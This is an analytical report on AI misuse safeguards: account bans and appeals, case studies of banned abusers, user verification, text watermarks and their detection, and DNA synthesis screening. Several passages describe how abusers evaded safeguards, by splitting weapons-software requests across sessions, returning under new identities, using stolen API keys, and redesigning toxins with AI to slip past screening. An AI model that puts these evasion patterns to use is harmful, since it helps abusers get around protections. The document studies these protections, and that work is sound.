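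There is slightly more evidence on false alarms. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned 1,700 of the bans. That is 3.3% of the appeals and 0.12% of the 1.45 million bans. Neither figure is the false alarm rate, because some wrongly banned people won't have appealed and some abusers will have appealed because they had nothing to lose. If 3.3% of all bans were mistaken, there would have been about 47,000 wrongful bans in six months. The real number is probably lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but Anthropic decides the appeals itself and could be repeating its mistakes.

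### What happened after the bans

Published cases show more about how bans work than the totals do, but they aren't a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable and novel.

In one of them, a group in northern Yemen was working on three weapons programmes, including a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km. It used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance and control software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, and the group split its work so that no single session revealed its full intent. Anthropic identified the group during an internal investigation into suspected weapons development and banned its accounts.

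By then, the group had already test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. But the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so it can still use the toolkit after a ban. The case is good evidence that account-level detection can find a serious weapons project that request filters only partly block. It's less encouraging about speed, because the group had already received quite a lot of help before investigators cut it off.

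The platform for virologists, which Anthropic discovered through the chikungunya application, recovered quickly after Anthropic banned all the associated accounts. Anthropic also worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic, and informed governments and other AI companies, which is about as thorough a response as a provider can manage on its own. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

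The scientists who used the platform also kept their access to Claude, through partner services that don't store customers' data. The operator sent biology requests to other, more permissive models. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude gave editorial help on some of its written results. In this case the classifiers may have achieved more than the ban, which delayed the operator by a few days. The classifiers kept Claude from helping with the most sensitive work, even if another company's model then helped instead.

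The classifiers also mattered more in the case of a researcher outside the US who was planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Humans have almost no immunity to such viruses, and about half of confirmed human cases are fatal, so a version that spread easily between people would be extremely dangerous. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks before Anthropic discovered the work in May 2026.

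Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of research, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. But the company is judging its own product, and it can't know what the researcher got from other companies' models. Still, limiting what users can obtain before anyone notices them means that slow detection does less harm.

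Theft creates a different problem because the account belongs to an honest customer. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, obtained several companies' API keys during their break-ins. These keys are secret codes that identify which customer is sending a request to an AI provider. They used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company's systems. Their requests would have reached the provider under the name of a customer it had reason to trust.

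Three weeks is a long time for criminals who worked this fast. In one break-in, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, they used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that reviews suspicious accounts the next morning would be too late to stop either attack, though it could still prevent later ones. Providers may be getting less time to respond, since Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published in November, describes attackers as moving to autonomous attacks.

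Abusers return to OpenAI and Google as well. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that the company had already exposed in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI was banning the operation's accounts again, and the operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. Google reports that groups linked to China have tried to automate the registration of paid accounts and have pooled accounts from several AI providers. Losing one account is a minor inconvenience for a group with a steady supply of new ones. Google disables the accounts it finds and also recommends that providers analyse the network traffic of the services that pool accounts, so that they can act against the supply.

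Providers can also block banned users from opening new accounts. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the accounts of a network in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked it from registering new ones. The network ran romance, fake-investment and police-impersonation scams. The effectiveness of such a block depends on how well the provider can recognise the same people when they return under other names, as the virology operator did.

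Sometimes the accounts are a small part of the operation. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russian campaign had set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They seem to have produced much of the centre's published material without AI, and a ban wouldn't stop them from producing more. Publicity might, because the centre depended on its staff and readers believing it was genuine.

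All three companies have described abusers who came back or had ways to replace lost accounts, but these cases don't show how often banned abusers return. Companies have little reason to write about a criminal who gives up after the first ban, and one who successfully returns under a new identity may not appear in a report at all.

### Checking who the user is

Anthropic argues that, for advanced biology, the solution is to know more about the user. It bases this on the cases of two researchers who worked on toxins. One of them used Claude to build an atlas of animal venoms and then a system for optimising the molecules in it. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also contained starting points for molecules that paralyse. Anthropic's classifier let most of this through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons.

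As with penetration testing, a provider can't reliably tell a user's purpose from the conversation, so a classifier strict enough to stop someone designing a paralysing agent would also stop someone designing a painkiller. Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the "only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Classifiers would still block the most dangerous content, but the programmes would let people do other sensitive work once the provider has checked that they are legitimate.

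The cases show the limits of classifiers, but they don't fully support Anthropic's conclusion, because no one has yet published evidence that such a programme separates good users from bad ones better than classifiers do.

Programmes of this kind already exist for security work. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic now sends higher-risk dual-use requests through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who defend computer systems keep using its models for that work. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In biology, Anthropic says other developers have taken steps like its own with their most capable models.

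Even imperfect verification helps. Abusers should be rarer among verified users, so a provider can give those users more freedom for the same amount of risk. Verification also makes a ban harder to evade. Someone who loses an anonymous account can open another in minutes, but a scientist who loses verified access under their own name can't easily get verified again under a different one. Rate limits would also work better because new accounts would be harder to get.

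False identities weaken that second advantage. The virology operator found new ones within weeks, and Google describes software that supposedly passes the routine checks on new accounts automatically. A programme that examines documents or contacts an employer would be harder to fool. But it would still check only the person who opens the account, and someone else may be using it. A verified customer can resell access or have a key stolen, as in the ShinyHunters case. Verified accounts therefore still need monitoring, perhaps more than unverified ones, because their users can do more damage.

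Confirming who someone is doesn't show what their work is for either. The people in Anthropic's biology cases are working scientists, and the company doesn't claim that they intended harm. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist who believed this could have passed an identity check, a background check and probably an interview.

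A provider can judge institutions as well as individuals, but it will then exclude many people who are doing nothing wrong. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Someone studying a local disease at one of those institutions would lose access because of their employer. Chikungunya, for example, has no licensed treatment, and scientists in the countries where it circulates have the most reason to study it.

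Verification is also likely to exclude people for less political reasons. A large hospital or security company can supply an official email address, a contract and a manager to vouch for its staff. A student, an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software may have none of these. If they can't qualify, they must defend their systems with weaker tools than those available to an attacker who has stolen a verified account. Providers could reduce the problem by accepting a record of past work or references from verified users, but reviewing those takes more time than checking a company's name.

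Privacy is a serious objection because these programmes combine proof of identity with a record of sensitive conversations. A list of named people who work on dangerous pathogens would be valuable to spies and criminals. Anthropic's own report describes one group of hackers that stole hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers from a technology provider, and another that took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Such records could also help someone pass an identity check under another person's name.

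Monitoring can also expose people who never agreed to it. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude as part of a distillation campaign. One of those customers, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, revealed internal code and working passwords, believing that only Moonshot's model would process them and having no way to know otherwise. Anthropic's investigators had good reason to investigate Moonshot, and they learned about the engineer's work in the process.

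Some customers avoid this risk by paying for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. Law firms and hospitals can have good reasons to want this. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators have no record to read afterwards, and the provider can't see a pattern that develops over weeks. The virology platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Anthropic could still investigate because the developers had also used Claude through other accounts while building the platform. If they had been more careful, Anthropic might have had little evidence beyond one blocked grant application.

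Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for offering advanced biological capabilities safely. A provider could still offer zero retention for ordinary work and require temporary storage only when customers want access to sensitive biology or cybersecurity functions. It could also store the classifier's flags without the text that caused them. An investigator could then see that an account had set off the same filter 30 times in a month, but would have to ask the customer why. A hospital would probably find that easier to accept than having its conversations stored.

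## Does watermarking AI output reduce harm?

Rate limits and account bans restrict the person who makes a request. A mark in the output can still help after the content leaves the provider, because it reaches people who know nothing about the account that generated it. Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to mark what their AI systems generate, and several of the largest companies now do so. Whether this reduces harm depends on how platforms, readers and investigators use the mark.

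### Watermarks, signed metadata and labels

A watermark is part of the content, hidden in a text's word choices or an image's pixels, and software needs the right key or detector to find it. Signed metadata is information attached to a file, such as which company's tool made it, with a cryptographic signature that reveals whether anyone has altered that information. The main standard for this metadata, C2PA, comes from an industry coalition. A visible label is a notice people can read, such as the words "AI-generated" under a video.

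Metadata can hold more detail than a watermark but is easier to lose. As OpenAI explains in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), uploading a file, changing its format or taking a screenshot can remove metadata, while a watermark is more likely to survive. OpenAI therefore puts both on its images. Text pasted into an email can't carry metadata, so only a watermark can mark it. Labels mostly rely on metadata and watermarks, since a platform that finds neither has to guess or trust the uploader.

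Signed metadata can also help authenticate real photographs. Camera makers use the same standard, as Anthropic notes in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A newspaper with an intact record from the camera has evidence that its picture is genuine. The absence of an AI mark is much weaker evidence, because the picture could have come from an AI tool that doesn't add one.

### How a detector finds the mark

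A language model writes one token at a time, and often several words would do equally well. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use this freedom to hide a signal. At each step, the software uses the preceding text to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green words slightly more likely. If the provider keeps the rule for the split secret, readers notice nothing, but someone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green words.

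Text without the watermark contains green words only by chance. The detector measures how far a passage departs from chance with a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words, and the bottom is the typical size of a random fluctuation. Suppose a passage has 200 words, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 of the words are green. Chance would give about 100, so the surplus is 30. The typical fluctuation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is about 4.2.

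About one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score that high. If a university checked a million essays written without AI and flagged only scores of at least 4.2, it would wrongly flag about 11. Allowing a false alarm rate of 1% would lower the threshold to about 2.3, which 117 green words would pass. The detector would then catch more marked text but wrongly flag about 10,000 of those essays.

These rates assume that each word is an independent coin toss, but real text repeats phrases and breaks that assumption in other ways too. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors using the z-score raise more false alarms in practice than the theory predicts. A provider should measure the false alarm rate on a large sample of human writing before anyone relies on the detector to accuse a student.

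Short passages are hard to identify even if the watermark works perfectly. A 40-word message with 26 green words has the same green share as the passage above, but its score is only 1.9, which a few in a hundred unmarked messages also reach. The recipient of a single message therefore couldn't be sure it was watermarked, but a platform that tested 20 such messages from one account together would get a score of 8.5 and could be nearly certain that the sender was using watermarked text.

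How well a watermark works also depends on the subject of the text. In Anthropic's example, a sentence that begins "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has only one correct next word, so the watermark can't influence which word is chosen. Computer code has the same problem because a different term would often break the program.

### What the deployed watermarks can do

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, the first text watermark used at large scale, in Nature in 2024. Unlike the green-list method, the software draws several candidate words according to the model's probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament whose winner is determined by a secret key and the preceding words. The key replaces the usual random number generator, so the watermark doesn't give the model a general preference for some words over others.

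DeepMind tested watermarking on live traffic by comparing users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates did not differ significantly, and people in a separate study who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. That removed a serious objection to watermarks, but the trial measured whether users liked the answers, not whether anyone was less likely to fall for a fake. In *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text*, the security expert Schneier (2024) thought the scheme looked "pretty good" because it could work on texts as short as 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

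Anthropic now uses a version of SynthID-Text. In early December 2026, its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 supported models, though six older ones may not apply them reliably under some settings. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region.

OpenAI has published more about how often its own system, textGrain, works. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. It found the mark substantially less often in mathematics. In October, OpenAI said it would add the mark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, the mark is off unless a business customer using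 the API turns it on. A scam written with ChatGPT in Cambodia and sent to a pensioner in Ohio would therefore normally carry no text watermark.

Mistral reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false alarm rate of 0.1% in *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026). This false alarm rate is a tenth of OpenAI's, but the figures don't show which system is better because passage length and subject affect the results so much. All these figures come from companies testing their own watermarks.

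Outsiders have trouble checking whether a watermark is present at all. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tested Claude without the key, using a published method that looks for statistical traces of a watermark. The method found nothing in ten initial set-ups, although it detected SynthID-Text on a small model that Desyatirikov had watermarked himself. A redesigned test found a suspicious shift in the word choices of Claude Fable 5.1 but none in two Claude models that were supposedly unmarked at the time. Under the planned analysis, the verdict was still "inconclusive" because Fable had refused 44% of the requests and the refusals were unevenly spread.

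Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, and one of them then showed a shift of the same size, without any refusals. This is decent evidence that the watermark caused the shift. But Desyatirikov found an equally large shift in an unwatermarked model from another company, so the size of a shift alone doesn't prove that a watermark caused it. For now, the public largely has to trust what a provider says about what it watermarks.

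People can weaken or remove watermarks, and Bengio and colleagues warn that they can also forge them.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to make the generated audio, images, video and text detectable by machines. Organisations that publish the results, which the Act calls deployers, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty to disclose text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

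These obligations apply from August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* explains that systems already on the market had a transition period for machine-readable marks. That period appears to have just ended, since BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported on December 2 that the marking duties took effect that day.

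Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission says about half are small and new companies. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code generally requires at least two marking methods because no single method is reliable enough. Files need signed metadata and an invisible watermark where the format allows both.

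Texts under 200 tokens don't need a watermark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained the exemption by saying that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The exemption is sensible, since detectors struggle with short passages. But it lets most text messages and social media posts, and many phishing emails, go without a watermark.

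California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers with over a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. It also requires large online platforms to show users any provenance data that content carries, starting January 1, 2027. Article 50 of the EU AI Act puts no such duty on platforms, only on the company that made the generator and the organisation that publishes the content. Criminals won't label what they publish, so viewers depend on the platform to find the provider's mark and display it.

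### From the generator to the reader

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight large social platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real*. Only YouTube told users, and it put the notice in the video's description, where few viewers would look.

One video is a small sample, but a larger audit the same month also found poor labelling. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted AI-generated images and videos on several platforms for *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering*. The platforms labelled only about 30% of 516 posts. Both tests took place before the new laws applied, so platforms may have improved since.

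Platforms that earn money from engagement may also have a commercial reason to keep labels discreet. Uuk's newsletter quotes Walter Pasquarelli, a Cambridge researcher, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated.

A visible label can change what people believe, though not always usefully. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline false had three times the effect. AI labels therefore slow the spread of some accurate reporting along with some lies, while fact-checks target the lies specifically.

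Labeling may have no effect when a message persuades by argument. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to their opinions or their willingness to share the message. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

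Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that warnings only partly counteract videos of fabricated events, even though a video of a confession is worthless as evidence if nobody confessed. In three experiments, they showed people deepfake videos of someone admitting to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most participants still relied on the video when judging the person, even if they had read and believed a specific warning that it was fake.

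Labelling only some fakes can also make the others more convincing. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*, whose first study had 5,271 participants. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the false headlines that carried them, but also made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. AI labels might have the same effect. Viewers who are used to seeing them could be more likely to believe a fake from a generator that adds no mark.

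These losses multiply. Suppose 70% of deceptive images come from tools that mark their output, platforms label 30% of the marked ones, and a label changes the minds of one in five viewers who would have believed the image. Labelling then prevents about 4% of the false beliefs (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2). If platforms labelled 90% of marked images, it would prevent about 13%. Apart from Indicator's 30%, these figures are invented, but they suggest that better watermarks will achieve little until platforms show people what the detectors find.

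### Which harms a mark can reduce

A watermark is most useful when someone lies about whether an AI was involved. The dating-app studio that Anthropic banned told customers that its service was fully human, but Claude wrote the messages. A watermark in those messages would have been evidence that this claim was false. Each message may have been too short to test alone, but an app store or regulator with access to the detector could have tested thousands together.

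Most fraud depends on a lie about who sent the message. In a phishing email, the scammer pretends to be the victim's bank, and it hardly matters whether a person or AI wrote the text. Many honest companies also use AI to write to their customers, so a mail filter that blocked watermarked messages would block a lot of legitimate email, and it would miss every scam written by hand. A watermark could at most be one clue among many, useful when a message is supposedly a personal note from a relative.

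Mail filters generally can't use even that clue yet. OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because it can miss watermarks and raise false alarms. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and fact-checkers, and to selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. Each company's detector detects only its own mark, so a filter would have to run every message through several of them. Images and audio are easier to check, since OpenAI lets anyone test them for its marks.

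Fact-checkers may benefit more than ordinary readers. When a picture of a supposed explosion spreads during an election, detecting a mark can show within minutes that an AI tool made or altered it. Failing to find one doesn't show whether AI was used. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* lists several innocent reasons why an image made with its tools might show no signal, including compression, cropping and age.

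Watermarks can also help investigators trace content to its source. If researchers find the same company's watermark in hundreds of posts from supposedly unrelated people, they know which provider to ask. Neither Claude's watermark nor OpenAI's detector identifies the user, so the provider has to find the account in its own records. A provider that stores its outputs can search them for the suspicious posts, unless it promised the customer zero data retention. The European Commission's study *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) treats this kind of logging as a separate method from watermarking.

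Tracing can find misuse that account-level detection misses, because it starts from the harm and works back to an account that may have looked ordinary. It remains largely unproven, since none of the misuse cases in the previous section began with a watermark. A match is also only a lead, because Claude may have translated or heavily edited a person's writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that even proofreading may leave a detectable mark. A journalist who used Claude to translate an article could be mistaken for the source of a machine-written one.

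Watermarks don't reduce the harm from dangerous instructions. Someone who asks a model how to make a pathogen more transmissible already knows that an AI wrote the answer, and nobody else needs to see it. Malware damages a computer just as badly with a watermark in it. Anthropic says its watermark has a negligible effect on working code and can appear in places like the comments, where the wording can vary. Analysts who recovered a criminal's source code might learn something from those comments, but only after the attack.

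A sexual image made without the subject's consent humiliates her even if every viewer knows it is fake. A watermark may help her prove to an employer that the image is fake, or show the police which company's tool made it. It does not restore her privacy, and the sites that host the image still have to remove it. Many such images may carry no watermark. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and whoever runs such a model can leave the watermark out.

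## How much protection does DNA synthesis screening give?

A company can stop someone from following dangerous instructions by refusing to sell them the materials, which a watermark cannot do. For some biological weapons, those materials include made-to-order DNA. DNA suppliers that screen orders check both the order and the customer, regardless of which AI model the buyer used.

The protection DNA synthesis screening gives depends on how well the software recognises dangerous DNA and how many suppliers use it properly. Researchers have tested the software fairly thoroughly, but there is much less public evidence about how suppliers use it.

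### From text to DNA

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as a string of four letters. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* gives the example of a scientist who orders DNA from a synthesis company to encode a protein that could help treat a rare neurological disorder. Companies can now make quite long pieces, and laboratories can join pieces into genes or even the complete genomes of bacteria and viruses. Researchers first built a virus from chemicals in 2002. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, this showed that the technology was dual use and led private companies to start guarding against misuse.

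Synthesis is a good place for a check because it is the step that turns a design into physical DNA. Before it, the design is a text file that anyone can copy for free, and afterwards the work moves to a private laboratory that outsiders can't see into. The synthesis itself is done by a company with specialised equipment, which learns exactly what the customer wants and where to send it. The company also has time to review the order, because it has to make the DNA before shipping it. An AI provider has to decide within seconds whether to answer a request, and it usually knows less about the person asking.

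AI can already design genomes, but a design is useless until someone makes the DNA, which is the step that synthesis screening checks. *ADAPT* (2026), a proposal for a programme to detect AI-enabled biological threats, notes that in September 2025 researchers published the first working genomes designed entirely by AI. These were for a virus that infects bacteria, and they resembled natural genomes closely enough for existing screening to detect them.

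### How a supplier checks an order

Suppliers usually begin screening an order with software that compares it with curated lists of sequences from pathogens and toxins, using the same kind of search that biologists use to find related genes (*CRC-Screen*, 2026). US guidance calls a dangerous match a "sequence of concern".

A DNA sequence can resemble part of a pathogen's genome and still be harmless. Bacteria share many genes for routine functions such as metabolism, so a piece of DNA from a deadly species may be identical to one from a harmless species. US guidance has therefore long recommended a "best match" approach. Screening software divides each order into short stretches and finds the closest known match for each stretch. It flags a stretch if the closest match comes from a regulated organism, unless an unregulated organism has the same sequence.

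A human expert then reviews the flagged order. If the match is genuine, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA, and may ask for a signed statement. Vaccine developers and makers of diagnostic tests often have such a reason. US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern, including the end user if someone else placed the order.

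The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it, or refuse it and alert the authorities. Alerting the authorities matters because a buyer who is only refused can try another supplier. The supplier also keeps a record, which investigators can check if something later goes wrong.

Much of this screening began voluntarily. Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and it had 34 members by 2025. Its members check orders against a shared database of restricted pathogens and follow a common protocol for vetting customers, keeping records, and refusing or reporting orders.

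### Tests on natural DNA

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared six screening software tools on 999 natural sequences, each 200 nucleotides long (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025, *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*). Of these, 499 came from genes linked to disease in regulated bacteria and viruses, and 500 came from organisms not known to cause disease. Four developers tested their own tools without knowing which sequences were which, and NIST ran the other two.

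Each of the six tools caught at least 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 97% of all 999 sequences correctly. On average, a tool missed about 1.5% of the dangerous sequences. The tools also rarely made the same mistake. Forty-three dangerous sequences got past at least one tool, but only three of those got past two, and none got past three. A majority vote among the tools would have classified every sequence correctly.

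Some of the misses were disagreements about which sequences count as dangerous. For example, one tool passed a sequence because it came from a gene that does routine metabolic work in many bacteria, but the database NIST used listed that gene as contributing to disease. Better definitions would remove some of these errors without any improvement in the software.

The test was also easier than real screening in some ways, because NIST tried to choose clear-cut examples and real orders include doubtful ones. The test covered only software, so the results don't show whether a supplier's staff would properly investigate a flagged order or approve it anyway because it came from a valued customer.

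### What false alarms cost

Thirty-three of the 500 harmless sequences were wrongly flagged by at least one tool, and the average false alarm rate per tool was about 1%. About half of the flagged sequences came from a harmless laboratory bacterium that has dangerous relatives. Biologists use this bacterium routinely, so a supplier could see many of these false alarms.

Suppose a supplier screens 100,000 harmless sequences a year and wrongly flags 1% of them. Clearing those 1,000 flags at an hour each would take one person about half a working year. A large company can easily absorb this work, but a small one may have nobody with the right expertise to spare. These invented figures leave out customers with a legitimate need for dangerous DNA. Their orders are flagged correctly, and those flags may take longer to clear because someone has to establish who the customers are and what they are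 doing.

False alarms can also weaken security. Laird and colleagues warn that the extra follow-up work tires staff, making them more likely to miss a dangerous order. A supplier could use several tools and investigate every sequence that at least one flagged. In the NIST test, this would have caught all the dangerous sequences but also flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones.

Cooperation between developers has reduced false alarms. An earlier version of one tool caught dangerous sequences well but flagged too many harmless ones. The tool's accuracy rose to match the others' after its developers joined an effort to agree on what the databases should contain.

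### Proteins redesigned by AI

NIST's sequences all came from nature, and software that looks for similarity to known sequences should do well on them. AI protein-design tools make detection harder. A protein's function depends heavily on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. Scientists use AI to find new sequences for medicines and industrial enzymes, but someone could use the same tools to design a harmful protein whose sequence doesn't closely resemble any on a screening list.

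In a Microsoft-led study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI tools to generate altered versions of proteins of concern, including toxins. They then estimated by computer which versions were more likely to keep their function, and tested whether four screening tools would flag them. They worked entirely in simulation and made none of the proteins.

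According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, most of the redesigned toxins might have evaded the screening systems suppliers were using. Some of these systems were considerably better than others before the update. The researchers spent ten months working privately with developers and suppliers on a software update, which they distributed to synthesis companies around the world before publishing. After the update, the tools detected an average of 97% of the designs judged more likely to work, according to the study's preprint (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*).

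The remaining 3% doesn't mean that three in 100 attempts to get a working toxin would succeed, because computer estimates that a protein is likely to work are often wrong, and only a laboratory test can settle it. A later laboratory study, which tested the whole process with harmless proteins, suggested that the AI tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and differs enough from the original to escape the updated software. But 97% is an average over four screening tools, so the weakest probably missed more than 3%. The update also works only at suppliers that have installed it.

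In a July 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same team (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the updated tools could still recognise redesigned proteins from shorter pieces of their DNA. They used 5,505 sequences encoding proteins of concern and 1,036 harmless ones. Of the four tools, two stayed reliable down to about 50 nucleotides without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better.

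The researchers scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which penalises both kinds of mistake:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool classifies correctly. FP is the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. At 50 nucleotides, the tools scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that got 90% of each right would score 0.8, and one that got 75% right would score 0.5. That difference is big for a supplier choosing a tool, but the best tool against redesigned proteins may not be the best against ordinary threats.

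The follow-up mostly measured what happens when the pieces get shorter. It included only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had caught at full length, so we can't use it to estimate how many redesigned proteins escape detection altogether.

Screening by similarity will probably become less effective as AI protein design improves. Wittmann and colleagues expect existing tools to become ineffective if AI can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. In July, they judged current models largely incapable of this. But Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote in November that the growing abilities of AI agents may already make many screening protocols inadequate without further updates. Developers will have to keep updating the software, as antivirus companies do.

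The longer-term alternative is to predict what a sequence does rather than check what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, which are the easiest to handle, and moving on to the more complex ways in which pathogens cause disease. Wittmann and colleagues say no such system is ready for operational use. They also doubt that very short pieces contain enough information for a reliable judgement. If they don't, suppliers would also need to consider the customer and the customer's other orders. Customer checks will therefore matter more if sequences become harder to interpret.

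### How many suppliers screen?

Screening software only protects against orders placed with companies that use it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, reports substantial differences in how suppliers screen. It also describes a test in which researchers obtained DNA corresponding to controlled agents from commercial suppliers. This test can't establish a miss rate for the industry, but it shows that good software benchmark scores don't guarantee that suppliers will stop a dangerous order.

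No one seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of suppliers that screen, or for the share of orders those suppliers handle. The consortium's 34 members promise to screen, and companies outside it may screen too.

Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 give some idea of how far the industry may have to go. It wants over 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those recognised the sequences, about 72% of all companies would catch a dangerous order.

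Sentinel's third target is to keep bad actors uncertain enough that they can't easily identify a careless supplier. This conflicts somewhat with openness, because a public list of approved suppliers helps honest buyers and outside researchers would like to see each supplier's test results, but both would also help dishonest buyers. Publishing results for the industry as a whole would be a reasonable compromise. Sentinel's last target is to keep DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get, since screening that badly slowed medical research would also do harm.

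The price of screening software shouldn't be a major obstacle. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated system that protects customers' confidential designs. Its developers hope it will encourage governments to require screening, since doing so wouldn't put their own companies at a disadvantage. Suppliers would still have to pay people to investigate flagged orders and vet customers, and a company that skips this work can charge less or deliver sooner.

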